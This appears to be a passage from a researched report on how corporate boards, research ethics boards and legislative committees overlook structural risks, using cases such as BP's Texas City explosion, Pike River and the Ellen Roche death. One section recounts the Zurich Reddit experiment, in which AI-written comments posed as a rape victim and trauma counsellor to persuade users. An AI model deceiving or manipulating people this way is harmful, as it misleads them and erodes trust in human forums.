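The study has two large gaps on safety. It counts items rather than hours, so a few seconds spent approving old minutes count as much as a long argument about a new project. It also has no category for safety, although the 34 state-linked companies from which the eleven came include ports, a railway, an electricity company and a munitions maker. A discussion of a dangerous crane could be filed under audit, regulation or general business, so the published figures don't show how many such discussions took place. The boards were also unusual in that their directors were appointed by ministers and earned between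 $185 and $350 a meeting.

In one episode from the minutes that bears directly on structural risk, a young chief executive was good at launching projects and finding money for them, but less good at running the company day to day. The board regularly received operational indicators from him until they became bad enough that he stopped reporting them. Many months passed before the directors agreed among themselves that he was the wrong person for the job. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach use the case to show that boards push out more chief executives than press releases suggest. It is also a real example of a chief executive withholding information from the board, as Adams and Ferreira predicted in their model of friendly boards, except that this board could have noticed that the indicators were missing.

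A larger sample comes from Italy, where companies must publish board minutes when directors vote on something that could move the share price. *Board meetings dynamics and information diffusion* (Bonini and Lagasio, 2022) examines 884 sets of minutes from 2004 to 2016. Directors very seldom dissented, and how much attention they paid depended on the size of the board, how busy they were elsewhere and the form in which they took part. They generally received the papers shortly before the meeting. Bonini and Lagasio suggest that the meetings may not achieve much, or that directors settle some matters beforehand, in which case it is hard to hold anyone to account. The sample is limited to matters that investors would care about immediately, so a long board discussion of corroded pipes would normally not appear in it.

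### More duties, about as many meetings

To spend more time on pipes, a board would have to spend less on something else. Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo (2026) argue in *Board Overload* that this has become harder because regulators, courts and investors have kept adding to what directors must oversee, while directors meet about as often as before. Their evidence combines data they collected themselves with surveys by firms that sell services to boards, and the two deserve different degrees of trust.

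The data come mainly from company filings. At the 24 largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, boards and their committees held a combined average of 32.75 meetings in 2005, 37.79 in 2015 and 34.92 in 2023. The 2023 average was 7 percent higher than in 2005 but 8 percent lower than in 2015. Few boards have created new committees to take on the extra work. By 2024, 14.9 percent of S&P 500 companies had a technology committee, 12.9 percent had one for environmental and social issues, and 2.4 percent had one for cybersecurity. The rest fit these subjects into existing meetings. Lockheed Martin's governance committee, for example, took on environmental and social oversight in 2018 and still met four times a year. The meeting counts don't show whether meetings became longer or shorter.

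Shapira and colleagues also interviewed eight directors and board advisers, recruited through personal referrals. One director described having ten issues and picking the top three, while the other seven either went unaddressed or came up in informal conversations around the meeting. Eight interviews with people recruited this way cannot show how common the practice is, but the account is believable, partly because it is not very flattering.

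According to Spencer Stuart, a firm that recruits directors, S&P 500 boards met an average of 7.7 times in 2024, compared with 8.1 a decade earlier. They had an average of 10.8 members in both 2015 and 2024. There is little reason to doubt these figures, since companies have to disclose them. Surveys by Board Intelligence call for more caution because the company sells software and advice for preparing board papers. It reports that a director of a large company receives a board pack of around 600 pages and spends three to four hours reading it, or 18 to 24 seconds a page. Assuming 400 words a page and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, reading the whole pack would take 16 hours.

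In the same firm's 2024 survey, 57 percent of directors had trouble finding the key messages in their papers, and 42 percent said that management was not open enough about bad news. The firm sells better board papers, so it has an interest in results like these. Still, one of the eight interviewees described packs of 800 pages at a relatively small S&P 500 company, so 600 pages does not seem wildly high. At 20 seconds a page, a director will take in a coloured chart or a single percentage, but will probably miss a paragraph about overdue inspections.

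Shapira and colleagues distinguish between how much each director can absorb and how much the board has time to discuss together, and they consider discussion time the tighter limit. Faster reading would therefore solve only part of the problem. Even if all ten directors had studied page 412, they would still need half an hour of the agenda to do anything about it.

### Defensive agenda-setting

When time is short, boards have to choose which items stay on the agenda. Shapira and colleagues argue that boards practise defensive agenda-setting to protect themselves from regulators, courts and investors. Directors then spend too much time on what is easy to observe and measure, and too little on strategy and on risks whose neglect would be less noticeable.

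Most items that boards feel unable to drop began with a scandal or disaster. After the accounting frauds of the early 2000s, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required American boards to oversee financial reporting actively. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators told bank directors to adopt and supervise policies against money laundering. Duties on bank capital followed the 2008 financial crisis, and duties on data security followed a series of cyberattacks on banks in 2016 and 2017. Regulators seldom remove a duty once the alarm has passed, so a board's agenda, like EPA's statutes, can reflect past emergencies even if every director weighs risks sensibly.

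Courts have added to the pressure since 2019. In cases involving Boeing and the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, among others, Delaware judges have examined which committees were responsible for safety and how long directors discussed it. In another case, the court criticised an audit committee for spending five minutes on reporting requirements. Shapira and colleagues read the memos for directors that law firms published on a prominent Harvard website after each decision. The lawyers advised boards to create committees, schedule regular compliance reports and take on new subjects.

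This is good evidence of the advice directors received but weaker evidence of what they did, because nobody has compared agendas before and after a ruling to see which items lost time. Items added for defensive reasons can still be useful. If fear of a lawsuit leads a food company's directors to discuss bacteria every quarter, their customers may well be safer. The harm comes when directors do only enough to look adequate in the minutes. Shapira and colleagues point out that even a purely cosmetic discussion uses up time. A board can easily have a regular safety item and learn almost nothing from it about the company's largest hazards, which was roughly the position of BP's directors in 2005.

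### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. For about three hours they pumped flammable liquid in without letting any out. The tower was 170 feet tall, but its level gauge covered only about the bottom ten feet and was wrongly calibrated. It showed the level slowly falling while the liquid rose to 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. When liquid spilled over the top, relief valves opened and sent it to a blowdown drum, an old vessel with a stack open to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack, formed a vapour cloud and ignited, probably at an idling pickup truck. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All of the dead were contractors who had come to work on a different unit. They were in or near office trailers, the closest of which was about 120 feet from the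 drum.

The 2007 final report of the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, found that operators had made mistakes that day, but that most of the tower's start-ups in the previous five years had also involved abnormally high liquid levels. Some operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The drum had released flammable material in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004. The refinery's managers had considered several times connecting it to a flare, which burns gas off safely, but had not done so. BP had asked its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25 percent in 1999 and set a target of another 25 percent for 2005. The danger had built up through decisions about budgets and staffing, and through delays in replacing equipment.

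The refinery's injury rate was low and had been improving. BP's managers followed this figure closely, and bonuses depended partly on it. Yet three workers died at the site in 2004, and 23 had died there in the 30 years before the explosion, about one every 16 months. A consultant's survey, finished two months before the explosion, found that workers were exceptionally afraid of a fatal accident. The refinery's own safety plan for 2005 listed the possibility that someone would be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

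The Chemical Safety Board concluded that BP's directors had not effectively overseen the company's safety culture or its programmes for preventing major accidents. No director was responsible for checking how well those programmes worked. The agency also found that relying on the injury rate had given a false picture of process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and releases from industrial plant.

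At the agency's urging, BP had meanwhile set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine all five of its American refineries. The Baker Panel's January 2007 report found that BP had mistaken better injury rates for acceptable process safety, and that its safety systems worked much less well than the company thought. The directors had monitored process safety using information presented by management, and had not ensured that management put an effective system in place.

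Both inquiries knew about the explosion before they began, so hindsight could have made the warnings look clearer than they were. The panel's findings are less exposed to this bias than those of most inquiries, because it also found serious weaknesses at the four refineries that had not exploded. Calling something a misallocation requires an estimate of the risk and an estimate of what attention could have achieved, and this case comes unusually close to having both. The record of deaths and releases was available before the explosion, and so were some remedies. Engineers already knew how to replace the drum with a flare, and moving the trailers would have cost very little. It is less certain that questions from directors in London would have led anyone to do either.

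### Why the injury rate was the wrong figure

In the United States, the standard injury rate is the number of recordable injuries, roughly those needing more than first aid, per 200,000 hours worked. That is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year, so a rate of 2 means about two injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers. Most of these injuries are cuts, falls, strains and burns. Gloves, handrails and tidy walkways prevent many of them, but don't stop a corroded pipe from bursting or fix a broken level gauge.

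Suppose a refinery has 2,000 workers (the numbers are invented). Over a few years, a safety campaign halves injuries. Meanwhile, managers postpone maintenance, and the chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people quadruples.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recordable injuries a year | 40 | 20 |
| Injury rate | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Chance of an explosion in a year | 1 in 200 | 1 in 50 |
| Expected deaths a year from explosions | 0.075 | 0.3 |
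| Chance of ten years without an explosion | 95% | 82% |

The board sees its injury rate fall by half while the expected number of deaths from explosions quadruples. Even the more dangerous refinery has no explosion in 49 years out of 50, and in those years the injury rate does not reflect the added danger. Ten years without an explosion should not reassure a director much either. If she initially thought a yearly chance of 1 in 200 and one of 1 in 50 were equally likely, those ten years should lower her probability for the worse figure only from 50 percent to 46 percent.

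Managers had reasonable grounds to expect the two kinds of accident to go together. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that injure nobody. Many safety programmes took this to mean that preventing small accidents would also prevent large ones. That may be true of accidents with the same cause, such as falls from ladders. Bad management could cause both falls and explosions, so a board should probably take a rising injury rate seriously. But a declining injury rate is much weaker evidence that the risk of explosions has declined, because a company can reduce falls without touching the causes of explosions.

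The injury rate is also easy to understand. It is a single number that works for a refinery or an office, and directors can compare it with last year's rate or the industry average. Hsee's experiments suggest that people give a number more weight when they can compare it with another. At BP this would have made matters worse, because the injury rate was the easiest number to compare but had little to do with the main hazard. Good financial results may also have weakened the board's scrutiny. The refinery had made roughly $1bn in 2004, and if BP's board behaved like those that Tuggle and colleagues studied, it had less reason than usual to ask hard questions. This remains a guess, because no transcript of the board's meetings is public.

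### What BP changed, and Deepwater Horizon

BP accepted all ten of the Baker Panel's recommendations. It appointed a former panel member as an independent expert to report to the board for five years on progress at its American refineries. It introduced a common operating system for its sites and began to track leaks and other process safety measures along with injuries. It also replaced blowdown drums and moved trailers away from hazardous units. In 2007, the oil industry's trade association issued guidance on where to put trailers, and in April 2010 it published a standard set of process safety indicators.

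In the same month, on 20 April, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by the contractor Transocean, and exploded, killing 11 people. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Earlier that day, the crew had lowered the pressure in the well to test whether the cement at the bottom was holding. The pressure rose again, as it does when oil or gas is getting in, but the crew accepted a harmless explanation and carried on. *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the presidential commission that investigated, traced most of the mistakes to management failures at BP, Transocean and the cement contractor Halliburton, and noted that many of the riskier choices had saved time and money.

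Senior managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the Deepwater Horizon rig on the day it exploded, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins describes their tour in *Disastrous Decisions* (2012). They asked about slips, falls and hand injuries. They entered the drilling cabin while the crew was puzzling over a pressure test on the well, but did not pursue the matter. The following year, Transocean told investors that 2010 had been its best year for safety, based on its injury statistics, and paid its executives bonuses accordingly. After public criticism, the executives donated the safety part of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

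A blowout three years after the Baker Panel's report is weak evidence that the reforms had failed, because one accident reveals little about a company's whole safety system. It is more informative to ask whether the directors had begun to receive useful figures about wells, and Hopkins argues that BP had not developed any. The company counted leaks, which are a sensible warning sign in a refinery. On a drilling rig, the relevant signs are kicks (unexpected flows of oil or gas into the well), how long crews take to notice them, and failed cement jobs. The independent expert could not fill the gap, because his assignment covered only the five refineries.

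The reforms had therefore mainly improved the board's view of refineries, the kind of plant where the last explosion had happened. This resembles availability bias, though starting with refineries was also reasonable, since the panel had just found serious weaknesses in all five. Even at the refineries, progress was incomplete. In October 2009 the federal workplace safety regulator proposed fines of $87m, then a record, largely because it believed BP had not finished the repairs it had promised at Texas City after the 2005 explosion.

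After the blowout, BP created a central safety department with the power to intervene in operations. It also appointed to its board Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and served on the Baker Panel. According to Shapira and colleagues, the settlement over the disaster required BP's board to oversee improvements in its contractors' drilling safety. They cite this as one more item on directors' crowded agendas, but this one at least concerned a major hazard.

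### Pike River

Injury figures also misled the board of Pike River Coal that year. The company was much smaller, with a single underground mine on the west coast of New Zealand's South Island. The mine was behind schedule and short of money, and its owners needed it to start producing coal in quantity. On 19 November 2010, methane exploded in the mine and killed 29 men, while two others escaped.

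A royal commission on the disaster found in 2012 that the safety statistics the directors received were mainly injury rates and time lost through accidents, which were little help in judging the risk of a catastrophe. The board's health, safety and environment committee had not met for 13 months before the explosion. The directors assumed that managers would tell them about any major problem, and did not check whether the mine's safety systems worked. When they met at the mine four days before the explosion, the chairman asked about gas, and the mine's manager answered that it was more of a nuisance than a serious obstacle.

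Lack of industry experience does not fully explain what the board missed. The chairman, John Dow, was a geologist who had spent decades at a large gold-mining company, though gold miners seldom have to deal with methane. He had also asked about the right hazard, but he had no figure to compare with the manager's answer.

Methane explodes when it makes up between about 5 and 15 percent of the air. In the 48 days before the Pike River disaster, workers' reports recorded methane at explosive levels 21 times, and at lower but still potentially dangerous levels another 27 times. The board did not see these reports. A lay director could have understood the numbers if someone had put them in the board pack with the 5 percent limit beside them. Structural risks are often hard for lay directors to judge, but this one had a measure almost as simple as the injury rate.

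Texas City and Pike River are well documented because people died there. Nobody investigates a board that watches injury rates at a dangerous plant but avoids disaster by luck, so the two cases cannot show how common the mistake is or how often it ends in one. New Zealand's Parliament still acted on them by passing the Health and Safety at Work Act 2015, which gives directors a personal duty to understand the hazards of their company's operations and to verify that it has the resources and procedures to control them.

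## What do research ethics boards examine, and what do they miss?

An institutional review board works from a list of required topics, which in the United States comes from the Common Rule, the main federal regulation on research with human subjects. An outsider who records a meeting can therefore check which of those topics the members raised. It is much harder to judge what a company's directors should have discussed, because they mostly choose their own topics.

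### How an IRB reviews a study

The Common Rule covers federally funded research on people. Williams (2005), in *Federal Protection for Human Research Subjects*, counted 19 agencies that applied it. Staff of the institutional review board (IRB) first check that the investigator's application is complete. Some low-risk studies, such as most anonymous surveys of adults, are exempt from most of the rule. A single experienced member can approve certain other studies if they involve no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of daily life. The rest go to a full meeting, where one or two members who have studied the application present it, the others ask questions, and the board votes.

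Before approving a study, board members must find that the investigators have kept risks as low as a sound design allows. The remaining risks must be reasonable given the likely benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. The investigators must also choose subjects fairly, obtain informed consent, monitor the data for signs of harm and protect privacy. Children, prisoners and others who may find it hard to refuse need extra protection.

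Boards have little time to review each study. The Bell report, a 1998 survey for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), found that boards met for between 9 and 50 hours a year and discussed a new study for 21 minutes on average, or about three minutes for each of the seven criteria. *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research*, from the American Association of University Professors, cites an NIH study in which boards rejected few proposals but approved fewer than 20 percent as submitted. Boards therefore influence research mainly through the changes they request.

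### Twenty recorded meetings

Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues' *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule* (2012) draws on recordings of 20 IRB meetings at ten leading American medical centres between 2006 and 2009, which included reviews of 104 studies. The researchers first read each application to see which criteria were relevant and which of those it had not adequately addressed. They then checked the transcripts to see whether the board had raised the missing points.

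| Criterion | Reviews counted | Board said nothing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair selection of subjects | 52 | 31 | 60% |
| Comparison of risk and benefit | 91 | 52 | 57% |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 32 | 54% |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 | 25% |
| Reducing risk | 82 | 17 | 21% |
| Protecting vulnerable subjects | 55 | 7 | 13% |
| Informed consent | 104 (all) | 2 | 2% |

Boards discussed consent in 102 of the 104 reviews (98 percent), and in 92 they questioned it or asked for changes. The other rows are not exactly comparable, because they leave out applications that had already covered the point, while the consent figure includes every review. According to Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, only 13 applications compared risk and benefit adequately. Even if boards also discussed the comparison in all 13 of those reviews, they would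 have discussed it in only half of the 104. The same generous assumption gives 84 percent for reducing risk, so consent's lead over risk reduction is much smaller than its lead over the comparison of risk and benefit.

Silence in a meeting doesn't prove that nobody considered the risks, since a member may have weighed them beforehand and found nothing to object to. But Lidz said boards often take benefits for granted because they assume that research is a good thing. He also said that the discussions he heard were thoughtful and serious but didn't cover everything. These were well-funded institutions whose members knew they were being recorded, so boards elsewhere may do worse, though that is a guess.

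The study also noted whether a subject came up, but not how long the board discussed it. An early report from the same project, *An Observational Descriptive Study of IRB Decision Making* (Lidz, Candilis and colleagues, 2009), complicates the usual reading of the 2012 figures. Committees appeared to spend most of their attention on reducing risk and on the quality of the research, and less than expected on the language of consent forms. But *Do IRB meetings follow the Common Rule?* (2013) quoted an IRB member who, on hearing the later results, said that the board spent all its time "fussing about the wording." The recordings support the claim that boards almost never skip consent, but they don't establish that it takes up most of the meeting.

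### The death of Ellen Roche

In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old technician at Johns Hopkins University's asthma centre, volunteered for a study of how the airways stay open. The researchers had her inhale about a gram of hexamethonium, a drug once prescribed for high blood pressure. She developed a cough the next day, entered hospital within a week and died on 2 June after her lungs failed.

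Hexamethonium was no longer approved in the United States and had never been approved for inhalation. The lead researcher's evidence that people could safely inhale it came from a few studies with about 20 subjects in all. He had searched a medical database that then went back only to 1966, so he missed papers from the 1950s that linked the drug to lung damage. The first volunteer developed a cough and shortness of breath, which the researcher did not promptly report to the IRB.

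The federal Office for Human Research Protections concluded that the Hopkins IRB had approved the study without enough information about the safety of inhaled hexamethonium, and that the boards there did not individually discuss most new studies at their meetings. The office suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Hopkins for several days.

The consent form was poor too. It called hexamethonium a medication and did not mention that it was unapproved or that it might cause lasting lung damage. But even if the board had carefully edited the wording, the form would not have warned Roche about the danger to her lungs, because nobody on the board knew of it.

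The old papers are easier to find in hindsight, knowing which drug and which organ to look up, than they would have been for the board. Still, a member with no medical training could have asked whether anyone had read the research from the years when doctors prescribed the drug. That question would have taken about a minute, and it might have stopped the study.

### What edits to consent forms achieve

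Ethics boards often rewrite consent forms, which can make the forms harder to read. In *The Effects of Local Review on Informed Consent Documents* (2003), William Burman and colleagues compared the approved model forms for two tuberculosis trials with the versions that came back from local IRBs at 25 sites. The boards had made a median of 46.5 changes to each form. About 85 percent of the changes altered the wording without altering the meaning, and some introduced errors. The edited forms were harder to read by almost one school grade.

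The boards' own model language is often no simpler. In *Readability Standards for Informed-Consent Forms as Compared with Actual Readability* (2003), Michael Paasche-Orlow, Holly Taylor and Frederick Brancati examined the sample text that IRBs at 114 American medical schools offered to investigators. Of the 61 schools that set a target reading level, five met it, and the text was on average 2.8 grade levels above the target.

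Better consent forms don't reliably produce better understanding. James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed trials of ways to improve it in *Interventions to Improve Research Participants' Understanding in Informed Consent for Research* (2004). Improved forms raised understanding significantly in 6 of 15 trials, and most of those six were of limited quality. Longer conversations with a member of the research team or a neutral educator raised it significantly in three of five trials, and the other two found gains that were not significant. In 2017, Christine Grady and colleagues reported that shortening the consent form of a large HIV trial by about two-thirds left participants' understanding about the same. This suggests that much of the text boards argue over makes little difference to the people who sign it, although removing a false promise of benefit is worthwhile even if average test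 scores stay the same.

IRBs have sensible reasons to work on the consent form. An investigator can rewrite a paragraph in an afternoon, but changing a dose or control group may mean renegotiating with a sponsor and several hospitals. Members also divide the work. A lawyer on one board told Lidz's team that he could not make sense of the medical side, so he checked whether the form fairly described the study and its risks. Another reviewer imagined her mother reading it. A lawyer who spends ten minutes on the form may improve it, but would probably achieve nothing by spending them on the pharmacology.

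This defence works only if someone else examines the pharmacology. Lidz's team found that medically trained reviewers played a much larger part than community members, and most discussion took place between the assigned reviewers and the chair. One physician said the board largely accepted that good minds had already checked the science when the NIH had funded a study. But Lidz pointed out that a cardiologist reviewing a kidney study probably doesn't know enough to identify its risks. He suggested sending such studies to outside specialists, as journals do, and giving the chair a checklist.

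Hardly anyone has measured how much harm ethics review prevents. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* found 198 papers on ethics review, of which 74 percent assessed administrative processes and only seven studied research participants. The claim that boards should spend less time on consent and more on risk therefore rests on argument and on cases like Roche's. The claim is reasonable, because one more edit to a heavily revised consent form probably prevents very little harm, but nobody has tested it by changing how boards spend their time and counting injuries.

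### Effects that the law tells IRBs to ignore

The Common Rule creates another gap that more time would not close. Under section 46.111, as quoted in Saint Louis University's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, an IRB "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained" as research risks. The section gives a study's effect on public policy as an example.

The exclusion is useful because it stops members from blocking a study of policing or welfare over their dislike of the policies its results might support. Predicting how others will use a finding is also hard, and an IRB of doctors, nurses and a lawyer has no special skill at it. But the rule treats benefits and harms unequally. Under the same paragraph, boards must count the importance of the expected knowledge in a study's favour, so they may consider the good its findings could do in the world but not the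 corresponding harm.

Ethics boards' focus on risks to research subjects matters little for much medical research, since the greatest danger is usually to the people who take the drug. In AI research, the subjects may face almost no danger while the finished system affects millions of people who never took part. Much AI research involves no human subjects. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) observed at Stanford University that many IRBs will decline to review a project that trains a model on public text. A board could follow every criterion in the Common Rule and never ask what the model might be used for.

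### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions. They wanted to know how well large language models could change people's minds. For some replies, another model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, that model's instructions falsely stated that the users had consented.

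The AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43 percent claimed a personal, professional or social identity. The researchers who posted the comments said they had read each one beforehand to make sure it was harmless.

The researchers told the Reddit forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. The moderators made it public in April 2025 and complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks, such as trauma, minimal. The researchers later decided not to publish.

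By the university's account, its ethics committee noticed the problems that were easiest to see, including consent, but could not require the researchers to fix them. It called the study exceptionally challenging and advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The committee's opinions were not binding, partly because of Swiss law. According to the University of Zurich's guide for applicants, *Wegleitung für Ethik Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the country's Human Research Act covers studies that aim to learn about human disease or the workings of the body, whatever methods they use. A study of political persuasion seems to fall outside it.

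The committee may also have reviewed a milder study than the one that took place. Ho (2025) reported for the Washington Post that the Reddit study was one of four in a project on reducing political polarisation. In a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the moderators alleged that the committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it first. Even an accurate study plan could not have included the comments, since the models had not written them yet. Samia Hurst, a Geneva bioethicist interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), said she would have required the researchers to get the moderators' permission and to let users withdraw their data afterwards. She admitted that she might not have foreseen an AI pretending to be a trauma therapist. To catch such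 output, a committee could ask for a sample before the study begins and again after the first week, though no source on the Zurich case records anyone trying this.

Some of the harm also fell on the forum as a whole. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they were arguing with humans, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. A committee that considers users one at a time may find that each faces a small risk and miss the damage to the forum. Hurst compares the moderators to the head of a school, whom researchers would ask before studying the pupils. Zurich's committee has said it will review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

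*Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025), which introduces software for these experiments, recommends telling participants that they will be talking to an AI, what the risks are and how the team will store their data. It also recommends that researchers get explicit approval from an ethics committee if they want to conceal the AI, and that they plan for participants who reveal something sensitive during the conversation.

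A study can follow all of this advice without addressing the long-range effects of its findings. Participants in the experiments behind *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) knew they were talking to an AI and agreed to take part after a warning that it might give them inaccurate information. Everyone the AI had tried to persuade of a conspiracy theory received a correction before leaving. The ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology judged the studies exempt. These participants were much better protected than the Reddit users, but the findings could help people spread conspiracy theories as well as stop them. Under US rules, an IRB should not consider that potential misuse when it assesses a study's risks.

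### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The Stanford philosopher Debra Satz complained in an email about a failed grant application that IRBs looked at risks to human subjects and ignored risks to human society. In Stanford University's *Q&A*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein said that her remark led him to the idea of an Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which began in 2020 at the university's institute for AI research. The ESR operates outside the Common Rule, so it can consider effects that an IRB must leave out. Researchers cooperate because they don't receive their grant until they have completed the review.

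Applicants write a statement of the risks their project poses to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They must also explain what researchers in their field should do about such risks and how their own design follows those principles. The organisers added the second requirement after early applicants named a danger and then argued that it was unlikely. Two academics, one from a related field and one from a different discipline, read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. A wider panel, with members from fields such as computer science, medicine, history and philosophy, discusses the most worrying cases. It can ask the researchers to respond or change their plans and, as a last resort, advise the institute not to fund the project.

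In its first year, the ESR reviewed 41 proposals that the institute wanted to fund. It asked for a response from all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every proposal. Some teams made substantial changes. For example, a team building AI tutors promised to design them for classrooms with a teacher present and to test them with diverse groups of students. Other changes were modest. A team working on sensors that detect stress at work had not said how it would stop oppressive employers from misusing them. After discussions with the panel, the team agreed to explain the privacy features of its design in all its papers, but such employers could easily ignore that explanation.

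Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the process again, and 58 percent thought it had influenced the design of their project. Stanford University reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 37 to 77 percent, which is wide because so few researchers responded. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that a few had applied because they liked the idea of the review. The survey measured opinions about influence, so it cannot show that the projects became safer.

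By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals. Stanford HAI (2024), a submission to the US National Science Foundation, reports which risks came up most often in the institute's projects. Bias came up in 80 percent, deliberate misuse in 61 percent, worsening inequality in 60 percent, privacy in 45 percent and errors by the AI in 34 percent. These figures measure how often someone noticed a risk. A panel free to consider every effect on society can still favour the familiar ones, and bias may rank first partly because academics have discussed it for years and know how to recognise it.

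The process has also helped researchers identify less familiar risks. One team wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic. While filling in the ESR's form, the researchers realised that someone could use their tool to find poisons. They proposed to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel thought this was not enough. The team consulted officials, companies and other scientists, decided that existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the ESR. The ESR then began to develop its own guidance on the misuse of AI in biomedicine. An IRB would probably never have seen the project, because it had no human subjects.

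The ESR's power depends on researchers needing the institute's money. Companies that fund their own AI research face no such review unless they set one up themselves. Microsoft's research division did this in 2013, with an ethics programme that covers more than the risks to individual subjects.

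## What do legislative committees examine, and what do they miss?

Each congressional committee has a broad subject, such as energy or transport, and its chair largely decides which issues within that subject get a hearing. Committees have no equivalent of the Common Rule's list of topics. Political scientists complained for years that committees used this freedom to avoid routine checks on federal agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, answered that the critics had been looking for the wrong kind of oversight.

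### Police patrols and fire alarms

In "police patrol" oversight, a committee examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations of Congress's goals. Its staff read documents and commission studies, and its members hold routine hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups learn about an agency's decisions and challenge them. Members wait for complaints and respond to them.

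McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms. Patrols mostly review sound decisions and, because they cover only a sample, miss many bad ones. With alarms, the people who complain do most of the searching. Legislators also get credit for solving a constituent's problem but none for reviewing an agency and finding nothing wrong. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) adds that officials who expect complaints may behave better in the first place.

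Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year, 100 of them harmful, and a committee's staff can check 200 (the numbers are invented). Checking decisions at random finds two harmful ones on average. If half of the harmful decisions lead to a complaint, and people also complain about 350 decisions that were fine, checking 200 of the 400 complaints finds 25 on average. But if the harm is so hard to recognise that only 1 harmful decision in 100 leads to a complaint, checking 200 complaints finds 0.6 on average, fewer than checking at random. The two methods find the same number when about 3.5 percent of harmful decisions lead to a complaint.

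### Harms that set off no alarm

People raise an alarm only when they can see the harm, know what caused it and have a reason to speak. A company that believes an agency has unfairly refused it a licence meets all three conditions, but for many structural risks nobody does.

When a refinery postpones maintenance, the risk of an explosion rises before there is any harm to see. Even deaths can be hard to see if they are scattered. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* opens with the alarm over tyre safety in the summer of 2000, when Firestone recalled 6.5 million tyres whose treads could peel off at speed. Two years earlier, an analyst at the insurer State Farm had noticed 21 such failures and told the federal safety regulator, which did nothing. The regulator eventually linked the tyres to 271 deaths. Each crash could look like an ordinary accident to the police who attended it,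 but the insurer received claims from all over the country. Congress responded to this fire alarm with hearings in September 2000 and soon set up something closer to a patrol, a law requiring manufacturers to send the regulator data on claims and injuries, but it acted only after the deaths.

Someone who gets lung cancer after decades of breathing radon at home cannot tell whether the gas caused it, and there is usually no company to blame because radon seeps out of the ground. This may partly explain why the EPA put so little effort into radon in the 1980s, although its own experts ranked the risk high.

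The people who understand a technical risk best often work for the company that creates it, and may have good reason to keep quiet. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. In 2015, a Boeing employee asked in an email whether this left the plane vulnerable if the sensor failed. Congress did not see that email until 2019. By then, it had already acted on manufacturers' complaints that safety certification was too slow, passing a law in early October 2018 that let them do more of the certification work themselves. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia later that month and another in Ethiopia the following March, killing 346 people. The law did not cause the crashes, because the regulator had approved the plane in 2017.

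Cameron and Gordon describe a model by Canice Prendergast in which an agency's clients complain when they are wrongly refused a service but not when they are wrongly granted one. If companies regulated for safety behave like this, legislators will hear far more about regulators who are too strict than about those who are too lenient, at least until there is an accident. In another model, judges dissent to alert a higher court, and a judge who dissents too often is ignored. In their own analysis of elections, Cameron and Gordon find that a challenger's warning can inform voters very well, but only if voters can check it with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can call it fake. Lay legislators probably face a similar problem. They can easily confirm that fish have died in a river, but not that a piece of flight software relies too heavily on one sensor.

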